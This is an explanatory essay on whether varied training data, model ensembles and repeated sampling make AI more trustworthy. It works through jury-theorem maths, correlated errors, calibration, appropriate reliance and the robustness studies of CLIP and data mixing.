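# Diverse Training Data, Model Ensembles and Alternative Answers as Routes to Trustworthy AI

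## What the three practices are and what they promise

Three practices recur in advice on making machine-learning systems more reliable. Developers can train a system on broad and varied data. They can combine several models, so that no single model determines the output. Or they can put the same question to one model several times and compare the answers. The idea behind all three is that different mistakes may cancel out, or at least show up as disagreement.

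A medical example recurs below. A woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks an online assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril, and in some patients the combination harms the kidneys, so the assistant should tell her to check with a pharmacist or doctor first instead of telling her to go ahead.

### Three ways to improve the answer

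Suppose the developer trained the assistant on the records of one hospital. Hospitals differ in their scanners, protocols and patients, and in how staff label cases. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes how local quirks can correlate with the diagnosis, and how a model can learn them as shortcuts. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, the model may learn to recognise the machine instead of the pneumonia, and then fail at a hospital that uses the same machine for everyone. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and those that differ from it in a way that matters for the task are called out-of-distribution.

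Training on many hospitals should weaken such shortcuts, because a quirk that predicts illness at one site may not predict it at another. How much it helps seems to depend on where the system will be used. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), pooling the records of three institutions raised the average score of one standard method by only 0.002 over training on each institution's own records. (The score, ROC-AUC, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of patients.) But those models were tested on patients from institutions they had trained on, where more varied data has less to add. In the X-ray experiments, which tested the harder case, pretraining on images from two sources improved the score by about 0.095 on a third source not used in pretraining.

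The second practice passes the woman's question to several models without changing their training. The set of models is called an ensemble, and each model is a member. The simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer even when it has less than half the votes. Where members produce probabilities, the developer can average those instead. The usual argument for ensembles is that members have different strengths. *PersianMedQA* (2025), a set of medical questions in Persian and English, showed that different models were strong in different medical subjects, so a member that is strong on drugs might make up for one that is weak on them. But a vote does not always improve on the best single model. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among twelve models got 88.0 per cent of medical questions right, while the best single model got 88.3 per cent.

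The third practice needs only one model. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, had copies of a single language model extract three facts about the heart from 500 notes by cardiac surgeons and anaesthetists, and counted how many copies gave each reply. They call the copies an ensemble too, but sampling one model repeatedly and taking a majority vote is more commonly called self-consistency. *Collaboration among Multiple Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering* (2025) combines the second and third practices by sampling each of several models ten times. It measures a model's consistency by the share of samples that gave the winning answer, so six votes out of ten make 0.6.

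### Why one model gives two answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it works with probabilities. Given a stretch of text, it computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous and varied body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant.

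Developers then shape the model's behaviour through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training procedure rewards some and penalises others. The rewards may be based on people's preferences between replies, or on automatic checks where these exist, as they do for sums and code.

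When the woman asks her question about ibuprofen, the software doesn't retrieve a stored answer but picks each token by a weighted random draw, which is called sampling. Suppose that after "You should" the model gives "avoid" a probability of 0.6, "ask" 0.3 and "feel" (as in "feel free") 0.1. Two separate draws agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so two replies differ at this word more often than not, and that difference affects the words that follow. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. With *T* = 0.5, the three probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one.

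Even then the replies can vary. Thinking Machines' engineering essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the servers, which process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

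This variation is a nuisance for someone who wants a dependable answer. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, lists it among the things that confuse users and make outputs harder to verify. The third practice tries to use the variation as a sign of likely error, on the theory that a model's replies will differ more on questions it is likely to get wrong.

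### The argument and its weak step

The reasoning behind the three practices is that every system makes errors, but systems with different training data, designs or random draws make them on different questions. When one system is wrong, the others will often be right and outvote it. When all of them are uncertain, their answers will vary widely, which warns the user. By the same reasoning, broad training data make errors cancel within a single model. For example, the quirks of two hospitals' data pull the model's weights in different directions and cancel out, while the patterns that predict illness at both hospitals remain.

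The second step is the weak one. If five models all learned from the same mistaken web page that ibuprofen is harmless with lisinopril, all five will tell the woman to go ahead, and their agreement will make bad advice look well supported. Errors are correlated when models or samples share them more often than independent ones would, and the size of the benefit depends on how common such errors are. Adding more models or samples also can't make up for missing knowledge. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues point out that a crowd of any size predicts a fair coin toss no better than one person does.

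According to the argument, there are also two separate benefits, a better answer and a warning. A vote produces the better answer without needing anyone's attention. The warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, for instance by letting the assistant abstain, which here means declining to answer and referring the woman to a pharmacist.

### What "trustworthy" covers

Advocates tend to say that these practices make AI more trustworthy. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the American standards agency is now revising, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system gives sound results dependably, does not endanger people, withstands attacks and recovers from them, operates openly with someone answerable for it, lets people understand its outputs, protects their privacy and keeps harmful bias in check. Variety might plausibly serve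 only some of these goals. Asking a model the same question ten times, for example, does not protect anyone's privacy. Even among the goals that variety might serve, a system can meet one without meeting another.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Robustness is how well performance holds up under distribution shift or deliberate attack. An assistant can be accurate on patients at its home hospital without being robust. Safe behaviour is distinct from both, since a model with an excellent knowledge of drugs might give a suicidal person an accurate answer about what dose would kill.

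Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of a hundred answers that the assistant gives with 90 per cent confidence, about ninety should be correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence and compute

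$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|conf(B_m) - acc(B_m)\bigr|$$

where |*B_m*| is the number of answers in bin *m*, *conf* their average confidence and *acc* the share of them that are right. If half the answers carry 90 per cent confidence and 80 per cent of those are right, while the other half carry 60 per cent and are right 60 per cent of the time, the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

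Good calibration alone does not help the woman much. If an assistant is right 70 per cent of the time and gives every answer 70 per cent confidence, its calibration error is zero, but she still cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

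### Trust is something else

The remaining goal is people's trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, from trust, which is an attitude that users grant or withhold. (Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues instead define "trust" as the probability that an answer with enough votes is correct, which on this distinction is a kind of trustworthiness.) In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose that researchers measure how much people trust a model, secretly make the model worse or better, and measure again. If trust doesn't change, it came from something else, such as an attractive interface.

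Experiments with medical advice show how easily this happens. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer questions that patients had posted online, and asked four physicians to judge the answers. Lay readers then rated the replies for trustworthiness from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. AI replies that the physicians had marked as low in accuracy averaged 4.06 and replies by real doctors 3.85, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, readers trusted the same accurate AI replies more when the label credited a doctor than when it credited an AI. GPT-3 is very old, and current models give far fewer bad answers. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients. But there is little reason to think that readers have become better at spotting mistakes in fluent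 text.

Length has a similar effect. When Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge from a model's explanation whether its answer was right, longer explanations raised their confidence. They did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." This matters for the second and third practices because an assistant that reports "nine out of ten samples agree" gives the user another reason to believe it, whether or not the samples' errors are independent.

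Researchers on automation have therefore mostly stopped treating more trust as the goal. They aim for appropriate reliance, which *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) explains as users accepting the system's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, reduces this to two rates, how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A user who believes everything scores 100 per cent on the first rate and zero on the second, and a user who believes nothing scores the reverse. A change that only makes people more trusting therefore raises the first rate and lowers the second. Explanations had roughly this effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), where they increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

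Passi and colleagues discuss an objection to this definition from the researchers Fok and Weld: if a person is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 99.999 per cent, following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, yet judging by outcomes counts that occasion as over-reliance. Benk and Sokol (2026) go further in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, arguing that the definition assumes someone can say which outputs are correct, and that for many decisions nobody can. Whether the woman should put up with the pain or accept some risk to be rid of it, for example, depends on what she wants, and she may still be working that out. Polling more models could help establish whether two drugs interact, which has a correct answer, but it could do little to help with her decision.

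### From bagging to self-consistency

Combining models is older than the language models people now apply it to. In 1996 the statistician Leo Breiman introduced bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. It draws many random samples, with replacement, from one training set, trains a model on each, and averages the predictions or takes a vote. In 2001 he introduced random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that also add randomness by letting each tree consider only a random subset of the input variables at each split.

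In 2017, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell of DeepMind proposed deep ensembles as a simple way to estimate uncertainty in neural networks. They trained several networks of the same design from different random starting weights, averaged the predicted probabilities, and treated disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency, which samples many chains of reasoning from one language model and keeps the most common final answer.

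Over these decades, the methods became easier to apply to large models, and the differences between the models or answers they combine became less fundamental. Bagging trains each model on different data. Deep ensembles change little beyond the random initialization. Self-consistency only samples repeatedly from one model, so every sample comes from a model with the same errors about ibuprofen.

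## Why combining different answers reduces error, and when it does not

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a jury's majority verdict would be correct. His theorem is still the usual starting point for arguments for polling several models. It assumes that every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely.

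### When a vote helps

Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril, and each has probability *p* of being right. The majority is right if three, four or all five models are. There are ten ways to choose three models out of five and five ways to choose four, so

$$P_5 = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

If five voters each have a probability *p* = 0.7 of being right, and their errors are independent, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168. The majority vote is therefore right 83.7 per cent of the time. With *p* = 0.4, it is right only 31.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than any of the voters alone.

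To see why one half is the turning point, take an odd number of voters, *n* = 2*m* + 1, and add two more. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing voters are split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. Two right newcomers rescue a group that was wrong by one vote, and two wrong ones spoil a group that was right by one vote. Writing *q* for 1 − *p* and subtracting the second probability from the first gives

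$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}(pq)^{m+1}(p-q)$$

Going from three voters to five at *p* = 0.7 therefore raises the majority's chance of being right by 3 × 0.21² × 0.4, or about 5 percentage points. Adding voters helps if *p* exceeds *q* and hurts if *p* is less than *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With enough tosses, the share of correct votes settles close to *p*, so the majority is almost certainly right if *p* is above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is below.

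Most questions people ask a language model have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to these cases and found that the requirement becomes weaker. Voters need only be more likely to choose the right answer than any single wrong answer. If each voter chooses the right answer with probability 0.4 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the right answer gets more votes than either wrong answer 41.0 per cent of the time with 11 voters, 60.5 per cent with 51 and 96.5 per cent with 1,001.

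How much the wrong answers differ can therefore matter as much as how common they are. If five voters are each right 40 per cent of the time and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, the vote is right 31.7 per cent of the time, as before. If no two wrong votes agree, two right votes are enough to win, and the vote is right 66.3 per cent of the time. A language model that repeats the same wrong answer from sample to sample is closer to the first case.

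### Voters who share their mistakes

Voters who never communicate are not necessarily independent, because the same things can influence them and lead them to make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room. In the ibuprofen example, the same mistaken web page influenced all five models.

Suppose each model is right 90 per cent of the time on three-quarters of the questions, but only 10 per cent of the time on the remaining quarter, where something in their common training data misleads them all. Within each group of questions, the models err independently. Their average accuracy is 70 per cent, and a majority vote among five of them is right 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent if their errors were independent across all questions. Adding more models cannot raise the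 figure above 75 per cent, because it makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the misleading quarter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia presents this as a general result. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. *Odds Law* (2026), which applies similar mathematics to groups of AI solvers, derives essentially the same limit. The result also helps explain why Condorcet's two assumptions are so hard to satisfy together. To make the voters independent, a theorist must hold fixed every influence they share. But some of the resulting situations will mislead everybody, and in those the voters are no longer more likely to be right than wrong.

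Shared mistakes also make unanimous agreement less reliable. If five independent voters with 70 per cent accuracy are unanimous, they are right 98.6 per cent of the time. In the example with misleading questions, where average accuracy is the same, a unanimous five are right only 75 per cent of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a user would see at least two advisers on each side of a question. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, this happens in about 61 per cent of cases, even though the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time. Splits are therefore normal even among accurate, independent advisers, and a lack of splits may mean that the advisers are making the same errors.

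These differences matter most when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Telling the woman to go ahead with a dangerous combination is worse than sending her to a pharmacist unnecessarily, so a developer might require all five models to approve. If each model independently approves 30 per cent of dangerous combinations, a simple majority approves 16.3 per cent of them and a unanimous panel 0.24 per cent. The unanimous panel also approves fewer safe combinations, only 16.8 per cent if each model independently approves 70 per cent. With the misleading questions, however, all five would approve 14.8 per cent of the dangerous combinations, so most of the protection is lost. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) suggests that developers can allow for such correlations. It fitted a statistical model, in which the strength of the correlation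 differs between good and bad cases, to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. The statistical model predicted the loss from errors on new items and could be used to choose how many votes to require.

### The error of an average

Where models produce numbers, such as estimates of a patient's blood pressure, a developer can average them. Let *y* be the truth, *qᵢ* the prediction of member *i*, and *q̄* the mean of *M* predictions. Each member's error splits into two parts, its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

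$$q_i - y = (q_i - \bar q) + (\bar q - y)$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and rearranging what remains gives

$$(\bar q - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(q_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(q_i-\bar q)^2$$

The squared error of an ensemble's mean answer equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their answers. Krogh and Vedelsby introduced this identity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994) and called the spread "ambiguity".

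Suppose the truth is 10 and two models predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The mean prediction is 10.5 and each prediction is 2.5 from it, so the spread is 6.25 and the squared error of the mean is 0.25. If the models predict 12 and 13 instead, the squared errors are again 4 and 9, but the spread is 0.25 and the squared error of the mean is 6.25. The first pair's mean is more accurate because the two predictions lie on opposite sides of the truth.

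Since the spread can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, but it can easily be larger than the best member's. In the second pair, for example, the model that predicted 12 had a squared error of 4 by itself. A large spread also doesn't by itself make the mean more accurate. Predictions of 3 and 18 have a spread of 56.25, nine times that of 8 and 13, but their average squared error is also higher, at 56.5, and both pairs have a mean of 10.5.

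The spread is useful in practice because a developer can measure it without knowing the right answers, but it doesn't reveal the error by itself. If the right answer is 10, predictions of 9.5 and 10.5 have the same spread as predictions of 12 and 13, but the first pair's mean is exactly right and the second pair's is 12.5.

### How many members an ensemble is really worth

The identity describes a single set of predictions. To see what usually happens as an ensemble grows, suppose that each member's error varies around zero with variance σ², and that any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of *M* errors is made up of *M* variances and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by *M*² gives the variance of the mean:

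$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(M-1)\rho)}{M}$$

With no correlation this is σ²/*M*, which shrinks towards zero. With any positive correlation it levels off at ρσ². A convenient way to express the loss is to ask how many independent members would give the same variance:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

| Members | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
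| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no ensemble is worth more than two independent members.

A shared bias is worse still, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. If every member overestimates by *b* on average, so does their mean, and the expected squared error becomes *b*² plus the variance above. Ten thermometers from a faulty batch that reads two degrees high will average two degrees too high, however closely they agree.

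The same formula is often applied to votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the accuracy of *M* correlated voters by treating them as *M*<sub>eff</sub> independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine language models judging how pairs of sentences relate were worth only 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, whereas independent voting would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

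For votes, though, the effective number measures how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, not how often the majority is right. Suppose voters are right 55 per cent of the time on two-thirds of questions and always right on the rest. Their average accuracy is again 70 per cent, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.21, so the effective number of independent voters never exceeds about 4.7, however large the panel. Yet a large enough panel is almost always right, because each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. A low effective number limits the accuracy of a large panel only if there are questions that most voters get wrong.

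### Diversity has a price

A developer can usually make the members of an ensemble more different, for instance by training each of them on less data. Whether this helps depends on how much worse it makes the members. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, analysed this trade-off using two standard ideas, bias and variance. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, with a fresh sample of data or different random starting weights each time. The bias is the error of the central prediction, and the variance is how widely the individual predictions scatter around it. Wood and colleagues proved that

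$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

Noise is the error that no model could avoid. Diversity is the spread that Krogh and Vedelsby defined, averaged over all the ways training might have gone.

The older identity holds only for squared error and a plain average, although Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work. Their decomposition also covers other measures of error, provided that the developer combines the predictions by the rule that matches the measure. One such measure is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for models that output probabilities, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The matching rule for cross-entropy is a rescaled geometric mean, which combines probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 into about 0.897, while an ordinary average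 gives 0.835.

Diversity is subtracted in the formula for the error, so more of it lowers the error if bias and variance stay the same, but may not if they rise. When Wood and colleagues added trees to a bagged ensemble that predicted Californian house prices, bias and variance stayed the same, and the whole improvement came from diversity. When they compared ensembles of small and large neural networks at recognising handwritten digits, the small networks were considerably more diverse, but the large ones had so much less bias and variance that their ensemble performed better. The trees in random forests had higher variance than those in ordinary bagging, which put small forests at a disadvantage, but with enough trees the extra diversity more than made up for it.

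The decomposition also limits how much an ensemble can gain when its members differ only through chance in training. Diversity can't exceed the average variance, and combining the members doesn't change the bias. Models of different kinds can do better because their biases may offset each other. If one kind overestimates by 2 on average and another underestimates by 2, each has a squared bias of 4, but their mean has zero bias. This is probably the best theoretical reason for combining different designs instead of retraining the same one.

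Majority votes have no equally simple formula. If two of three models answer yes and one answers no, the vote is more accurate than the average member when yes is correct and less accurate when no is correct, although the models disagree equally in both cases. Wood and colleagues proved that when answers are scored as right or wrong, the benefit of diversity depends on the correct answer, whatever the rule for combining them. That benefit can be negative, as it is for the five voters with 40 per cent accuracy.

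### Choosing which models to combine

A developer who can make only a few model calls per question has to decide which models to use. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) studied this choice for true-or-false questions. They looked for the set of *k* models whose answers have the highest mutual information with the truth. Mutual information is the number of bits by which seeing the answers reduces uncertainty about the truth. If true and false are equally likely, that uncertainty starts at one bit.

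If the models err independently, the best *k* models to combine are the *k* most accurate. Turkmen and colleagues illustrate the proof with three models whose error rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Reversing one in three of the second model's answers at random raises its error rate to 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.4, the same as the third model's. Anyone who has the second model's answers can therefore imitate the third model, so replacing the second with the third gains nothing.

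This result assumes that the developer combines the answers in the best possible way, and a plain majority vote may be much less accurate. Three independent models with accuracies of 90, 60 and 60 per cent reach only 79.2 per cent by majority vote, because the two weak models can outvote the strong one. The optimal rule for independent models gives each vote a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's accuracy. The weights here are 2.2 for the strong model and 0.4 for each of the others, so the strong model's answer is always chosen.

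When errors are correlated, accuracy is no longer enough. Three models that are each right 80 per cent of the time but always make the same mistakes are no better than one of them. Replace two with models that are right only 75 per cent of the time but err independently, and the majority is right 86.3 per cent of the time. Turkmen and colleagues break down what a new model adds to an existing set as follows, assuming that the pattern of errors doesn't depend on whether the correct answer is true or false:

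$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy} - \text{redundancy} + \text{error dependence}$$

Accuracy here is the information that the new model gives about the truth by itself. Redundancy is the overlap between its answers and those already collected, and error dependence is the overlap between its mistakes and theirs. The formula adds error dependence, even though this appears to reward shared mistakes, because good models often agree when they are both right, and subtracting redundancy alone would penalise that agreement too heavily. For example, an exact copy of a model with an error rate of 0.2 has an accuracy term of 0.28 bits, a redundancy of 1 bit and an error dependence of 0.72 bits. Its gain is 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0, which is correct because a copy adds no new information.

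Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how far correlated models can go. In their model every question has a hidden difficulty that affects all the models alike, and each model adds some random variation of its own. If all models have accuracy α and their hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error of an unlimited ensemble approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

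where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With 80 per cent accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, even infinitely many models are wrong about 12 per cent of the time. (This ρ describes the hidden scores and is larger than the correlation between the mistakes themselves, so it doesn't belong in the formula for the effective number.) A cleverer way of combining the answers would not help, because in this model the majority vote is already the best rule.

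An ensemble's votes don't show which questions are hard, and Turkmen and colleagues call the information lost as a result the "price of difficulty". In the earlier example, the votes on misleading questions look just like the votes on ordinary ones. Someone who knew which quarter of the questions misled the models could reverse the vote on those and be right nearly every time.

In their experiments, choosing the models well reduced error slightly. They turned 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical questions, into 8,366 true-or-false ones, and had twelve models from 2024 and 2025 answer them without reasoning. They used 80 per cent of the questions to estimate how the models' answers related to the truth, and tested on the rest. The best single model was wrong 17.1 per cent of the time, the five most accurate models together 17.0 per cent, and the five selected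 using the information measure 16.3 per cent. Those five were two strong OpenAI models, selected first, and three weaker ones from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the error rate was 14.1 per cent for the best set of six, 14.9 for the six most accurate models and 15.1 for the best single model.

Putting too much weight on difference when selecting models worked worse than ignoring it. A selection rule without the error-dependence term chose an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the least accurate of the twelve, as its second medical model. Together, the five models it selected were wrong 17.3 per cent of the time with the best combination rule the team could estimate, and 22.0 per cent of the time with a plain majority vote.

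Using all twelve models was also a mistake, with an error rate of 18.8 per cent. Turkmen and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of data, since their combination rule had to learn what each of 4,096 possible patterns of answers meant from about 6,700 examples. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a plain majority vote of the twelve, which needs no training, was wrong 18.9 per cent of the time. The weaker models probably increased the error as well.

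## Broad training data and performance in unfamiliar conditions

The formulas for ensembles depend on counting votes, so they don't show how much broad training data helps a single model. Broad data could help in two ways. The first is coverage, which means that the training set includes the conditions in which the system is later used. For example, if the developer adds X-rays from a hospital that uses portable machines for every patient, such hospitals are no longer unfamiliar to the model. The second is invariance, which means that the model learns from variation in the data to ignore what doesn't matter. A model trained on X-rays of sick and healthy patients from ten kinds of machine may stop using the machine as a clue, and so perform well on an eleventh kind.

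The difference between coverage and invariance matters most in conditions that nobody foresaw, because only invariance could help with things missing from the training data. Researchers can rarely tell the two apart from test scores alone, since training sets gathered from the web are too large for anyone to know everything in them. They have spent several years trying to distinguish them, mostly with image classifiers.

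### Measuring robustness against a line

Most of this work starts from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 classes such as "payphone" and "rocking chair". Researchers have built other test sets with the same classes but different pictures. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process with small differences. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles against random backgrounds.

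A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on these sets too, so a high score on sketches may only mean that the model is good at recognising things in general. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed effective robustness to allow for this, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, set out how to calculate it. They take many models trained on ImageNet and fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new test set from accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of another model *f* is its height above that curve:

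$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = acc_{out}(f) - \beta\bigl(acc_{in}(f)\bigr)$$

A typical ImageNet model loses about 12 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images from the web, loses about 6. If both score 75 per cent on ImageNet, they score about 63 and 69 per cent on ImageNetV2, and the 6-point difference is CLIP's effective robustness.

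The curve becomes nearly straight after a change of scale, which replaces each accuracy by Φ⁻¹ of that accuracy, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, derived the line for a simple classifier with two classes. Let θ be the direction that separates the classes in the training data, θ₁ and θ₂ the corresponding directions in the old and new test sets, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ measures of how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each. Then

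$$\text{slope} = \frac{s_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{s_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}$$

The line does not depend on the amount of training data or the training method. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a model with 84.1 per cent accuracy on the old test has 69.1 per cent on the new one, and a model with 97.7 per cent on the old test has 84.1 per cent on the new one. Both models lie on the same line. More data of the same kind moves a model along its line, and only different data can move it to another. Experiments have mostly agreed with this, even for models trained on a random 1 per cent of a dataset.

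The measure has two weaknesses. Random guessing is equally inaccurate on every test, so a model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. When Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred ways of wording the class descriptions that CLIP uses, some made it appear more robust only by lowering its accuracy. Effective robustness also compares two test sets without accounting for whether the training data resemble either of them. A model trained on thousands of sketches can therefore score well on ImageNet-Sketch just because it has seen similar images.

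### What made CLIP robust

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images, teaching it to match each one to its own caption. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the class name that fits it best. CLIP was more robust on test sets such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet than models from years of work on better algorithms, but it differed from earlier models in so many ways that the cause was unclear. It was trained on far more images, and different ones, with captions instead of labels and a different training objective, and it used written descriptions of the classes at test time. Dataset size was an unlikely explanation, since adding more data of the same kind does not change the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these other test sets.

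To test whether captions made OpenAI's CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the text that people had posted on Flickr with 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model to match the photographs to this text, as CLIP does, and another to predict the photographs' usual class labels. The two models were about equally robust for their accuracy, and much less robust than CLIP. Starting with CLIP's trained language component made the caption model more accurate but no more robust.

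They also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from YFCC, a dataset on which CLIP-style training does produce robustness. It contains nearly 15 million Flickr images with English text. One model learned from the images and captions together, while the other learned from the images alone and then from class labels that a simple text search had assigned to about 1.7 million of them. The caption model scored 37.9 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 19.9 per cent on the shifted test sets, compared with 35.7 and 18.8 for the other. The two models had similar effective robustness, which was higher than that of models trained on ImageNet. Training objectives like CLIP's also gave little or no benefit when applied to ImageNet pictures.

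Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its training images, which they describe as more diverse. Captions helped only indirectly, by sparing OpenAI from labelling web images by hand. The experiments are convincing about captions and training objectives but are weaker evidence for diversity, because the team compared different collections without varying diversity alone, and Flickr photographs differ from ImageNet's in other ways too.

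### Mixing sources gives a compromise

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a model trained on two sources is more robust than models trained on either one, as it should be if variety itself produces robustness. They used six collections of captioned images, each containing between 5 and 15 million examples. These were YFCC, LAION (which comes from a crawl of the whole web), and collections from Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and other web pages. No source gave the best results on every test. Shutterstock was best on sketches and Reddit on ObjectNet, and Wikipedia's more careful curation gave it no general advantage.

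The team then trained models on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. On each test, the line for these models lay between the lines for 15 million images from either source alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million images did not improve robustness either, as the line stayed in the same place. Nguyen and colleagues therefore say that mixing dilutes the robustness of the best source.

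In their simple classifier, this follows from arithmetic. A source's slope is its resemblance to the new test divided by its resemblance to the old test. Mixing two sources averages the numerators and denominators separately, which always gives a slope between the original two. For instance, an equal mix of sources with slopes of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 has a slope of 0.4/0.65 ≈ 0.62.

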